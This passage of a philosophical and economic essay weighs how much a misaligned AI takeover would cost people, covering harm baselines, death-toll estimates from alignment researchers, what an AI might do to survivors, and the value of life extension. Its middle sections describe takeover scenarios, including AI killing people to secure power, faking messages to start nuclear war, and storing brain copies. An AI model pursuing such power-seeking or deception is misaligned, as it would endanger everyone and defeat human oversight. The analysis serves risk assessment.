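The counterfactual account sometimes gives an answer that seems plainly wrong. Suppose one company's AI kills everyone, but a rival's AI would otherwise have done so a year later. On this account, the first takeover hardly harmed anyone, because each victim would have lived only one more year. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, thinks the account goes wrong in such cases because it judges every act by the same test. He proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to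 the question at hand. Someone asking what humanity loses if any AI takes over could then leave the second takeover out of the baseline, but a rival company deciding whether to continue its own project would still have to consider it.

A historical baseline avoids the question of what would have happened without the event. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of harming that uses one. In its simplest form, a historical baseline compares people's condition after an event with their condition before it. By that standard, a bloodless takeover that left everyone's health, income and freedom as they were would harm nobody, because nobody had yet received the extra centuries. But the same test has trouble with ordinary cases. It counts a deaf child as harmed if she goes blind, but not if someone cancels an operation that would have restored her hearing, because she was already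 deaf. Many people would say that the cancellation harmed her greatly.

### Weighting the baseline by its probability

Nobody knows whether the benefits would have arrived. Let q be the chance that a person would have received them if the takeover had not happened. The expected life remaining without the takeover is then

(1 − q) × 40 + q × 1,400 = 40 + 1,360q years.

With q at 0.5, a person who dies in a takeover loses 720 years in expectation. With q at 0.1, the figure is 176.

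| Chance q that the benefits would have come | Expected years lost per death | Total if everyone dies | Share due to lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 328 billion | none |
| 0.01 | 54 | 440 billion | 25% |
| 0.1 | 176 | 1.4 trillion | 77% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 5.9 trillion | 94% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 11.5 trillion | 97% |

These are averages over what might have happened. Half of people would lose about 40 years and half about 1,400, allowing for the ordinary variation in how long people live, so no individual would lose exactly 720. The chance also depends on a person's age, health and country.

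The value of q has to be the probability that the benefits arrive if there is no takeover, because the baseline is a world without one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, a 40% chance that aligned AI delivers the benefits, and a 40% chance that neither happens. Then q is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5, and the expected loss per death is 720 years. Setting q at 0.4 would give only 584 years. The correction grows as takeover becomes more likely. Someone who gives takeover a 90% chance, and aligned AI with all its benefits a 5% chance, should also set q at 0.5 rather than 0.05.

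The 0.5 is how much people lose if the takeover happens when it might not have, and so how much they stand to gain from preventing it. It may seem too generous to the argument, since on the pessimist's figures people had only a 5% chance of ever getting the benefits. But both numbers are correct, because the 5% describes what people can expect from the future as a whole.

Another way to handle uncertainty is to ignore unlikely goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of people who seem to suffer no harm even though their lives could have been better, such as someone who is not a genius. The philosopher Kai Draper suggests that missing a good is harmless in such cases because the good was highly improbable. If goods with less than a 10% chance were ignored, a person with a 9% chance of life extension would count as losing 40 years in a takeover, while a person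 with a 10% chance would count as losing 176.

A jump that large is hard to defend, because multiplying by q already gives unlikely goods very little weight. If q is one in a thousand, the lost benefits add about 16 months to the 40 years. Draper's suggestion may still explain why we don't pity people for missing unlikely goods, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover has no obvious reason to treat a 9% chance as zero.

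### Whether a missed benefit is a harm

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still say that nobody has been harmed. On this objection, 40 of the 1,400 years already belonged to the victims, and the other 1,360 were a benefit they never received.

Carlson and colleagues discuss a standard example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman's decision harms him. That sounds absurd to most people. Batman has failed to benefit Robin, which is different from harming him. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a similar case in which a friend decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You are much poorer than you would have been, but it seems odd to say that your friend's death has harmed you.

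Justin Klocksiem, who defends the counterfactual account, replies that Robin suffers a harm but Batman doesn't harm him, because Batman is neither causally nor morally responsible for it. Carlson and colleagues object that someone who does a thing that is a harm to Robin surely harms Robin, just as someone who gives a kick kicks. They also doubt that the distinction answers the original objection that Batman's decision seems harmless, whoever is responsible for it.

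They also worry that Klocksiem's solution makes harm far too common. It seems to rely on "negative" events, such as Jimmy's not receiving a $50 bill. If we allow those, a person suffers harm whenever someone fails to benefit them. Even if Jimmy gets the $50, his not getting $1,000 would count as a harm.

The argument from lost benefits concerns an ordinary event, the takeover. People might well have been better off without it, so the counterfactual account classes it as a harm like any other. By contrast, a world in which nobody ever builds aligned AI may contain no single event that makes people worse off, even if they die at the same age as the survivors of a takeover.

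One reply to the critic is to stop using the word "harm". Everyone agrees that Robin is worse off without the clubs, and a consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their outcomes are, needs only that fact. Living to 1,400 is better for a person than dying at 70 if the extra years are good, and calling the difference a harm or a missed benefit doesn't change its size. This reply works for consequentialists, but it doesn't answer the critic for anyone else.

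Another reply is that a takeover removes a prospect people already have. You have no complaint if a friend decides not to send you a parcel, but you do if a thief takes one from your doorstep, even though you never held it. Suppose medical trials are succeeding and people can expect treatment within a few years. AI systems that seized the laboratories and stopped the work would be like the thief.

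The critic can answer that AI would have made the medicine, so a misaligned AI that declines to make it is more like the friend. This seems right about a system that only refuses to help, but a takeover that gave AI systems lasting control over the world would also let them stop people from developing the medicine themselves or building other AI to do it. How much of the prospect survivors would lose depends on what the AI systems would do with their power.

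The comparison with theft also becomes weaker as q falls. People have some claim to a treatment that is nearly ready, especially if their taxes and work helped produce it. It is much harder to say that they already possess a one-in-a-hundred chance of a treatment that nobody has begun to design.

### Theories that need the harm claim

For a utilitarian who counts only existing people, missing out on a year of life counts as much as losing an equally good one. The same is true for anyone asking what would be best for themselves, and for an economist who adds up what people would pay for longer lives. So none of them needs to show that missed benefits are harms.

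Some theories compare the complaints that each person could make about a policy. These theories don't depend on whether a loss is called a "harm", but they do depend on the baseline. A person who will die at 70 under one policy but could have lived for centuries under another has a large complaint if both policies were available. If no available policy would have led to aligned AI, the person can complain only about any years lost from an ordinary lifespan.

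The harm claim matters most to people who think we have a stronger duty not to harm others than to help them. They can already condemn a company that risks a takeover, since killing people is a harm on any plausible account. To say that the company also risks harming people by depriving them of extra centuries of life, they need a concept of harm that includes lost benefits. The counterfactual account provides one, but it also counts Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs as a harm, and few people think he had a strong duty to hand them over. A concept of harm broad enough to cover every missed benefit seems too broad to support a strict duty. Neil Feit, who also defends the counterfactual account, has suggested that harm should play a smaller part in moral theory than philosophers usually give it. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

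Someone who accepts the stronger duty not to harm would do better to argue that a takeover deprives people of something they have a claim to, as in the stolen parcel case. If that argument fails, the lost benefits can still matter. Most people who distinguish harming from failing to help think there is some reason to help, particularly when the stakes are high. Either way, a person deciding whether to fund safety research is deciding whether to help.

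Suppose a missed year counts for only a tenth as much as a year taken from someone's ordinary lifespan. With q at 0.5, a death in a takeover is then as bad as losing 108 ordinary years (the 40 ordinary years plus a tenth of the 680 missed ones). That is much less than 720, but still well over twice 40. With q at 0.1, the loss is equivalent to about 54 ordinary years, so the lost benefits make only a modest difference.

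## What a takeover would leave to those who survive it

The third premise is that a takeover would deprive everyone of the benefits of aligned AI, including the people who survive it. That depends on how many people the takeover kills and on what the AI systems in power then do for the rest. Several researchers have estimated the number of deaths, but they have written much less about what survivors would receive, which can make far more difference to the total loss.

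### Estimates of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He reached his expected death toll of about half by combining a 25% chance of extinction with an average of about 35% killed in the other cases. He also counts as dead anyone whom an AI alters so drastically, without their informed consent, that they would consider it as bad as dying.

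Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had expressed a similar view two years earlier in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He was estimating the probability of a very large death toll, while Greenblatt was estimating the average share of people killed, so the two estimates aren't quite the same.

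Soares is more pessimistic. He argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them all, and he doubts that developers are on track to build one with the right kind of concern.

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate argued in 2026 that superintelligent AI will probably kill either very few people or everyone, so a death toll near half is unlikely. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. An AI strong enough to destroy them would probably be strong enough to kill everyone. The critic put the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, at 29%, the chance that AI would kill fewer than 1% of people at 63%, and the chance of anything in between at 8%.

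Those percentages cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. For takeovers alone, the critic expected about 89% of people to die. Both figures can hold only if hardly any of the futures with few deaths are takeovers, so the critic gave little weight to a bloodless takeover.

### Killing to gain or keep power

People could endanger an AI system only slightly more capable than humanity by attacking its data centres or building a rival. Soares emphasises the danger of a rival, because a civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than catching every attempt. Christiano adds that weaker systems might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

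Greenblatt guesses that, if nothing else had already wiped people out, the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because killing people provokes resistance. An AI might likewise take control gradually and have nothing to gain from a massacre along the way. Other participants objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI could do without them. Greenblatt accepted that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps human plotters, but still thought the comparison useful.

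Another participant worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking messages between human commanders, if it had enough robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

An AI has less reason to kill people once its power is secure. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from humanity using very few of its resources. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little energy compared with what human bodies need. If so, the most dangerous period is when AI systems can challenge humanity but can't yet be sure of winning.

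### Death as a side effect of expansion

AI systems could also kill people without trying to. If they tried to gain as many resources as possible, they might build factories and power stations so fast that the waste heat boiled the oceans. Soares notes that they could also freeze the Earth by surrounding the sun with energy collectors. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive.

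But the motive might not need to be strong. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Christiano estimates the share at between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that humanity spends far more than that on things most people hardly care about.

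Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this much motivation at about 85%. He sees a 20% chance that this motivation would fail to save people anyway, for example because the AI was impatient or because rival AI systems were racing each other to expand. Together, these figures give roughly a 70% chance that weak concern is present and enough to save people. After some adjustments, he put the chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of people at 25%, and later raised it to about 35%. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of the resources.

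One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. Disagreement about this probability accounts for much of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, and nobody has observed AI systems after a takeover, which could settle it.

Another reader questioned whether an AI that cared a little about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, and the AI could have other uses for it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern. Even people who lean towards utilitarianism probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and an AI might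 be similarly reluctant to destroy those who already exist.

Greenblatt also thinks an AI might keep people alive as part of a trade with aliens. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive, or it might act on a guess about what distant civilizations would offer without ever contacting them. He considers such trade a more important reason for hope than kindness. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored copies of people's brains to aliens, but sees this as an exotic possibility that doesn't remove the basic danger.

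### Caring about people in the right way

In his reply to Christiano, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubted whether this would help the humans who already exist. People who protect nature might still remove some of its cruelty if they could. Similarly, an AI that liked humans might replace them with a version it preferred, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

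He and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a weak preference for human welfare. Even a preference that free people get what they want leaves open who counts as a person, which wishes matter, and what happens when someone wishes for something disastrous.

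The objection is especially strong on a person-affecting view. If an AI kills everyone and fills the Earth with happier beings modelled on them, an impersonal view may count the new lives as partial compensation, but those lives do not benefit the people who died.

AI systems could still hit this narrow target. Developers train them on human writing and try to make them considerate, so their aims are not a random draw from everything a mind could want. Greenblatt notes that humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings, although this too is a narrow target. His critics answer that humans are a single example, and that minds formed differently may not share the trait.

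### What survivors would receive

Estimates of deaths leave out much of what survivors could lose. One commenter under Soares's post specified that, for the estimate, an AI does not "kill" people if it lets them live a normal human lifespan but doesn't make them immortal. Counting lost benefits would mean counting a loss of 1,360 years for each of those people.

The benefits survivors receive would depend on why the AI spared them. If it spared them only because they were harmless, it would have no reason to develop medicine for them, and they might be worse off than before. Greenblatt says that an AI that cared only slightly about people might still wreck the environment while keeping them alive in shelters. Survivors who lost their farms and hospitals could have fewer than 40 years left to live.

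If the AI wanted to keep humanity as a specimen or for a possible buyer, it might look after people's bodies without caring what they wanted. It might also scan their brains and store the data. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that stored copies would take fewer resources to keep than living people and be easier to trade. Greenblatt agreed that being stored as a copy that never runs is no better than death, but he expects an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so.

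An AI that wanted to satisfy people's own preferences would be far more generous. Greenblatt expects this desire to be an important part of an AI's motive for sparing people, and most of those it spared would presumably ask for good health. He estimates that a patient AI would lose much less by giving humanity an entire star after a few decades than by accepting the short delay needed to save people. Medicine for 8.2 billion people would take even fewer resources than a star. So if an AI could keep people alive and cared about what they wanted, it is hard to see why it would let them die of old age.

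This makes the third premise weaker than the other three in one respect, because losing control of the world doesn't by itself mean losing life extension. The premise holds if the AI is indifferent to people, or if it cares about them but not about their wish to go on living. It fails, at least for the survivors, if the AI gives them what they want.

### The average loss

A simple formula combines the death toll with the treatment of survivors. Let f be the share of people killed and s the average number of years left to each survivor. The dead have no years left, so the average across everyone alive at the time of the takeover is (1 − f)s. With aligned AI, the baseline chosen here, everyone would have had 1,400. The average loss is therefore

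1,400 − (1 − f)s years.

| What happens in the takeover | f | s | Average loss per person | Total for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | none survive | 1,400 years | 11.5 trillion |
| A quarter die and the rest live ordinary lives | 0.25 | 40 | 1,370 years | 11.2 trillion |
| Nobody dies and everyone lives an ordinary life | 0 | 40 | 1,360 years | 11.2 trillion |
| A quarter die and the AI gives the rest life extension | 0.25 | 1,400 | 350 years | 2.9 trillion |

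If survivors have 40 years left, each extra 1% of the population that dies adds only 0.4 years to the average loss. If the AI shares life extension with them, each extra 1% adds 14 years, and the deaths account for the entire 350-year loss.

The death toll therefore has little effect on the total unless the AI shares the benefits, in which case it has the largest effect. This claim about totals doesn't mean that the deaths of two billion people in the second case are unimportant, or that those people lose no more than the survivors do.

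It also depends on treating the benefits of aligned AI as certain. If people had only a 1% chance of receiving them, each person would lose about 54 years in a takeover that killed everyone, and about 14 in one that left everyone with an ordinary life, so sceptics about life extension are right to focus mainly on the death toll.

At Greenblatt's expected death toll of one half, the average loss depends heavily on whether the AI gives survivors life extension. If p is the chance that it does, and survivors otherwise live ordinary lives, the average loss is 1,380 − 680p years. That is 1,312 years if p is 10%, and 700 if survivors are certain to get life extension.

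Estimating deaths and generosity separately and then combining the averages would overstate the loss, because an AI that spared more people would probably treat them better too. Suppose an AI is equally likely to kill 80% of people and leave the rest with 40 years each, or to kill nobody and give everyone 1,400. The expected loss is 696 years per person. Putting the average death toll of 40% and the average of 720 years per survivor into the formula would give 968.

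A different baseline can even make a takeover look like a gain. Bostrom remarks that, on his assumptions, the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", since it might not kill everyone. His baseline is a world that never builds superintelligence, where people have 40 years left. Survival alone isn't enough to support the remark. If half of all people died and the others lived ordinary lives, the average would fall to 20 years. Survivors would need more than 80 expected years each to bring the average above 40. A 3% chance that the AI would give them 1,400 years, with ordinary lives otherwise, would be about enough.

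### Freedom and lives worse than death

These calculations treat every year of life as equally good, whoever is in charge. Survivors of a takeover would have no lasting say over their laws, their surroundings or the future of their society. The guards that might make it safe for an AI to spare people would also watch them for the rest of their lives.

How much losing self-government would matter to someone is hard to judge. Many people already live under governments they can't remove, and most of them still find their lives worth living. But even for someone who values self-government only modestly, the loss adds up over a long life. If living under AI rule made each year 10% less valuable, a survivor with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of four good years, and one with 1,400 years left would lose the equivalent of 140. If a quarter of people were killed and the rest received life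 extension, including this loss would raise the average loss per person from 350 years to 455.

Dependence on the AI would also make those 1,400 years less secure. A 0.07% chance each year that the AI changed its plans and killed everyone would halve life expectancy, just as an equal risk of war would. Survivors could do nothing to reduce that risk.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes several ways an AI could keep people alive and still ruin their lives. It might separate them permanently so that they couldn't kill each other. It might hold them to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer their development until they became something they would once have found repugnant. Or it might move everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first people to master that world would become dictators for as long as the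 stars last. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, because they don't expect an AI to keep people alive.

Some lives could be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that this might happen if an AI harms people to carry out a threat against some other being that cares about them. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to kill or harm humanity, but he doesn't rule it out.

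In the formula, s is negative for a life worse than death, so the average loss can exceed 1,400 years. If an AI killed nobody but gave everyone 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary years are good, the loss would be 2,800 years per person, twice that of extinction. If the AI did not extend lives and people lived 40 such years, the loss would be only 1,440. Life extension, which makes a generous takeover so much better than extinction, would therefore make a cruel one much worse.

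Even a small chance of centuries of suffering matters a lot. If survivors of a bloodless takeover would otherwise live 40 ordinary years, a chance of about 3% that they would instead suffer for 1,400 years would make the takeover as bad for them, in expectation, as immediate death. It would also cancel the benefit of an equal chance of 1,400 good years. These figures assume that the AI would not let survivors die when they chose. If it did, the danger would be much smaller.

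## What a much longer and richer life is worth to the person

The fourth premise is that the benefits of aligned AI are worth a great deal to each person who would get them. In the standard figures, every year counts the same, so someone who dies with 1,400 years ahead of them loses 35 times as much as someone who dies with 40. But winning a second million changes a life less than winning the first, and the same could be true of extra centuries.

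### What more wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the growth that AI might bring. He published the paper in a journal the following year. It starts from the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year, u(c) is the utility, or well-being, they get from that year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. American estimates of the value of a 40-year-old's life are around $10 million. If that person would live another 40 years, each year is worth $250,000. That is about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6.

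How v changes as people get richer depends on gamma, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At gamma 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never pass a ceiling. At gamma 2, for example, Jones's formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is a multiple of today's average American consumption. Someone with the average has a utility of 6. Ten times as much consumption raises it to 6.9, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

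With these preferences, unlimited wealth would make each year of an average American's life at most a sixth better. Over 40 years, that is worth about 6.7 extra years at today's standard of living. If gamma is 3, it is worth about 3.3. Both are far smaller than the 1,360 years that life extension might add.

Jones first applied these preferences to a simple choice about how long to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10%, but there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 1% of v is less than 10%, so people should stop when v reaches 10.

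| Preferences | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Gamma 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Gamma 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Growth makes people more cautious, because a richer person has a better life to lose and gains less from extra money. This happens sooner at higher values of gamma. The results are also sensitive to the risk. If the AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, nobody in the table should run it, since 2% of 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

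Jones relies on a large economic literature that concentrates on gamma values above 1, and on an implication of lower values, rather than estimating gamma himself. If gamma were 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. He finds this unappealing, which is a reason to doubt that gamma is so low but not a measurement of it.

Gamma may also differ from person to person. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his institute, SIEPR, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

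Extra wealth matters more to people who have less. At gamma 2, unlimited wealth would make each year 40% better for someone who consumes $20,000 a year, which over 40 years is worth 16 extra years. But the formula doesn't work for the poorest countries. It implies that life isn't worth living on less than about $5,700 a year, while output per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 and people there plainly value their lives. Abundance must be worth more to them than to Americans, but we can't use this formula to estimate how much more.

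The ceiling also reflects what money can buy today. If advanced technology made it possible to turn resources into well-being in new ways, as Bostrom suggested in 2003, years could become much better than the formula allows. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom therefore gives life after superintelligence a separate quality weight, and tries making each year twice or ten times as good as now. If each of the 1,400 years were twice as good, they would be worth 70 times as much as 40 ordinary years.

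### Why longer life is different

In Jones's second model, AI can improve medicine as well as growth. Without AI, people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so their life expectancy is 100 years, and consumption grows by 2% a year. Using AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the outset. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, so life expectancy rises to 200 years.

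| Preferences | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Gamma 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Gamma 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For cautious people, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, while doubling their life expectancy justifies a risk of more than one in four. Nearly all of that larger acceptable risk comes from the extra years, not from faster growth. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the largest acceptable risk would still be about 26% at gamma 2 and 25% at gamma 3.

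Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Extinction takes away years and medicine adds them, so the two can offset each other, whereas the value of extra wealth has an upper limit. If people cared equally about all their years, doubling life expectancy would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. The figure is nearer 25% because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year.

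His calculation covers future generations as well as people alive today, but the results don't depend on including future generations. He uses the birth rate only to reduce the discount rate, so someone who ignores future births and discounts at 1% would get the same numbers.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people feel the first is worse, and he accepts that this could justify more caution. Some of them may feel this way because of the loss of future generations, which someone who counts only existing people would have to leave out.

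The argument from lost benefits therefore depends more on life extension than on abundance. If AI made everyone rich but did nothing about ageing, people in rich countries would have fairly little to lose beyond their ordinary lives, unless AI also made life better in ways that money can't buy now. But apart from the 1% discount, Jones gives every year of life the same weight. If years also lose value as they add up, or the further off they are, his exception is weaker.

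### Caring less about later years

Some people care less about a benefit the later it comes, even if they are certain to receive it. Economists call this pure time preference. Bostrom's medium rate is 3% a year. That rate excludes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the mortality hazard already covers it.

At a rate of 3%, the present value of living for another T years is

(1 − e^(−0.03T)) / 0.03

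which gives 23.3 years for a life of 40 more years and 33.3 for one of 1,400. The longer life is then worth only 1.4 times as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times. Bostrom's own model lets people die at different ages around the two averages. This changes the present values to 18.2 and 32.6 and the ratio to 1.8, which is still very far from 35.

| Discount rate per year | Present value of 40 years | Present value of 1,400 years | Ratio |
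|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 39.2 | 753 | 19 |
| 1% | 33.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 1.5% | 30.1 | 66.7 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 23.3 | 33.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17.3 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

Even a discount rate of 0.1%, too small to affect most ordinary decisions, nearly halves the ratio. At 3%, stopping ageing altogether is worth little more than doubling the human lifespan to 150. Doubling it would leave the average person about 115 years to live, with a present value of 32.3 years. The 1,285 years after that would add only one more year of present value.

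Discounting reduces the value of better years much less than that of extra years, because people would start to enjoy the improvement straight away. If each year were twice as good, 1,400 years discounted at 3% would be worth 2.9 times as much as 40 ordinary years. An impatient person therefore has more to gain from better years than from extra centuries, the reverse of the result in Jones's model. On Jones's figures, though, wealth alone couldn't make an average American's life twice as good. Most of the improvement would have to come from better health or something else that people can't buy today.

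It is doubtful that people should discount future years of their own lives at 3% a year. A 20-year-old who did so would value a year at age 70 at 22% of a year now, and should be willing to give up four years in their seventies for one more in their twenties. Many people act as if they discounted this way, but few would defend it, and most would regret the trade at 70.

Behaviour is a poor guide to how much people value the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Explaining this by a constant discount rate would require a rate of about 50% a minute, which would wrongly imply that the swimmer is indifferent to what happens in an hour.

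A person could have better reasons to give less weight to their distant future, such as having little in common with who they will be in a thousand years. But that would justify discounting in proportion to how much the person changes, not at a fixed rate of 3%. At that rate, a year of life a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth of a year today.

### When each extra year adds less

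A patient person might still value the nine-hundredth year of life less than the fiftieth because so many others have come before it. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. If every year were equally valuable, they would have no reason to refuse.

To represent this reluctance, Bostrom gives a life of x years a value proportional to x^(1 − γ), where γ describes how quickly extra years, rather than extra money, lose value. The years are quality-adjusted, so a better year counts for more. He takes his values of γ from studies in health economics, using 0.15 as the low case, 0.26 as the medium case and 0.35 as the high case.

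At a gamma of 0.26, doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The 1,400th year is worth about 40% as much as the 40th. A life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, compared with 20 times at the low value of gamma and 10 times at the high one.

This kind of diminishing value weakens the argument much less than a 3% discount rate does, because the value of a life still grows without limit as the life gets longer. Discounting caps the value of even an endless life.

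The studies can't show what the curve looks like over centuries, because no one has had to choose between lifespans of that length. Another curve fitted to the same kind of choices has a ceiling, though Bostrom reports that it usually fits less well. He sets its steepness to match his medium case for a life worth about 65 discounted years. On this curve, 1,400 undiscounted years are worth about 6.7 times as much as 40. Two curves that nearly match over ordinary lifetimes can therefore differ by a factor of two in the value they give a very long one.

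### Boredom

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. He took the title from an opera about a woman who has used an elixir to live for 342 years. She has become indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses to take any more of the elixir. On the standard figures, about four in five people would live for at least another 342 years, long enough to find out whether they would come to feel as she did.

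Williams's argument rests on categorical desires, his term for desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as the wish for a good dinner next week, matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. Williams thought a person with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires. If their character changed enough to supply new ones, it would be unclear whether the future person was still them in the way that mattered to them.

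This conclusion is about endless lives, so it doesn't directly apply to a life of 1,400 years. But *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) describes a broader version of the objection, in which boredom becomes unavoidable once lives are significantly longer than ours.

The bioethicist Leon Kass raised a similar doubt about much smaller extensions. He asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis, and whether parents who had raised a family would want another ten years of it. Mosakas replies that added years needn't match the earlier ones to be worth having, and that Kass pictures a long life as repeating the same few activities. People who love something tend to space it out, and if they tire of it, they can do something else.

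Kass also worries that people would stop taking life seriously without a deadline. Mosakas answers that even people who didn't age could still die in an accident at any time. He adds that people who believe in an eternal afterlife don't seem to love others any less.

Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, considers three ways someone might escape boredom in an endless life. They might have an unlimited supply of projects that suit their personality, have one project that never stops being interesting, or return to old projects after forgetting about them. Each depends on traits that people can't easily judge in themselves, so Gorman concludes that nobody should feel confident about living forever.

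But people offered life extension wouldn't have to live forever if they could stop treatment or choose to die. Someone who became bored after 200 years would still have had those 200 years, five times as many as the average person can now expect. Boredom would then limit the benefit without making it a harm. Mosakas similarly argues that it is more sensible to live longer and find out than to accept an irreversible death because of a guess about how one will feel.

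The philosopher Larry Temkin is more cautious. In *Is living longer living better?* (2008), he thinks we should favour living well over living longer, and continuing to have children over immortality. In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, he said we don't yet know whether living longer is living better. His preference for living well counts against life extension only if people have to choose between the two, and the first premise is that aligned AI would provide both.

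Temkin also worries about what a society of very long-lived people would be like. This concern is harder to answer by pointing to each person's own interests, because a long life might be good for someone if only they had it, but less good if everyone had it and, for instance, the same people held power for a thousand years.

### A full life and a fair share

Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that people need only a certain amount of life. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer does little more for a person. The average person alive today has 40 years left and would reach about that age without any help from AI. The extra years AI could add would then be worth close to nothing, although people could still lose the improvement in the quality of their lives.

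Taken strictly, the view also implies that a healthy 75-year-old killed in a takeover loses almost nothing. Few people would accept this about their own parents. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because they confuse age with what now comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. He sees no reason why people's years should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored their health and their friends lived on with them.

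He cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf overestimated how much time the patients would give up. When the researchers asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

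This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health, but it is much less informative about people in their nine-hundredth year. So a weaker version of the full-cup view could still be true, in which years beyond the ordinary lifespan are worth something, but less than ordinary years. If each of those extra years was worth a tenth of an ordinary year, 1,400 years would be worth 176 ordinary years, or 4.4 times as much as 40.

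The "fair innings" view is about fairness between people. It holds that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, so those who haven't had one should come first when medical care is scarce. Bostrom notes that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years too. Someone can therefore hold this view and still believe that the extra centuries are worth a great deal to the person who gets them.

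A government that gives priority to helping people with short lives would count the first 70 years of each life for more than the next 70, even if each person values them equally. A takeover that killed children would then be worse than the number of years lost suggests, and the loss of anyone's tenth century would add relatively little.

### Giving the years to new people

In *How much life does a man need?*, Gregory Lewis accepts that longer lives could be good for those who live them but argues that extending life is immoral. His reason is that because the universe can support only a finite amount of life, fewer people can exist if some take more of it.

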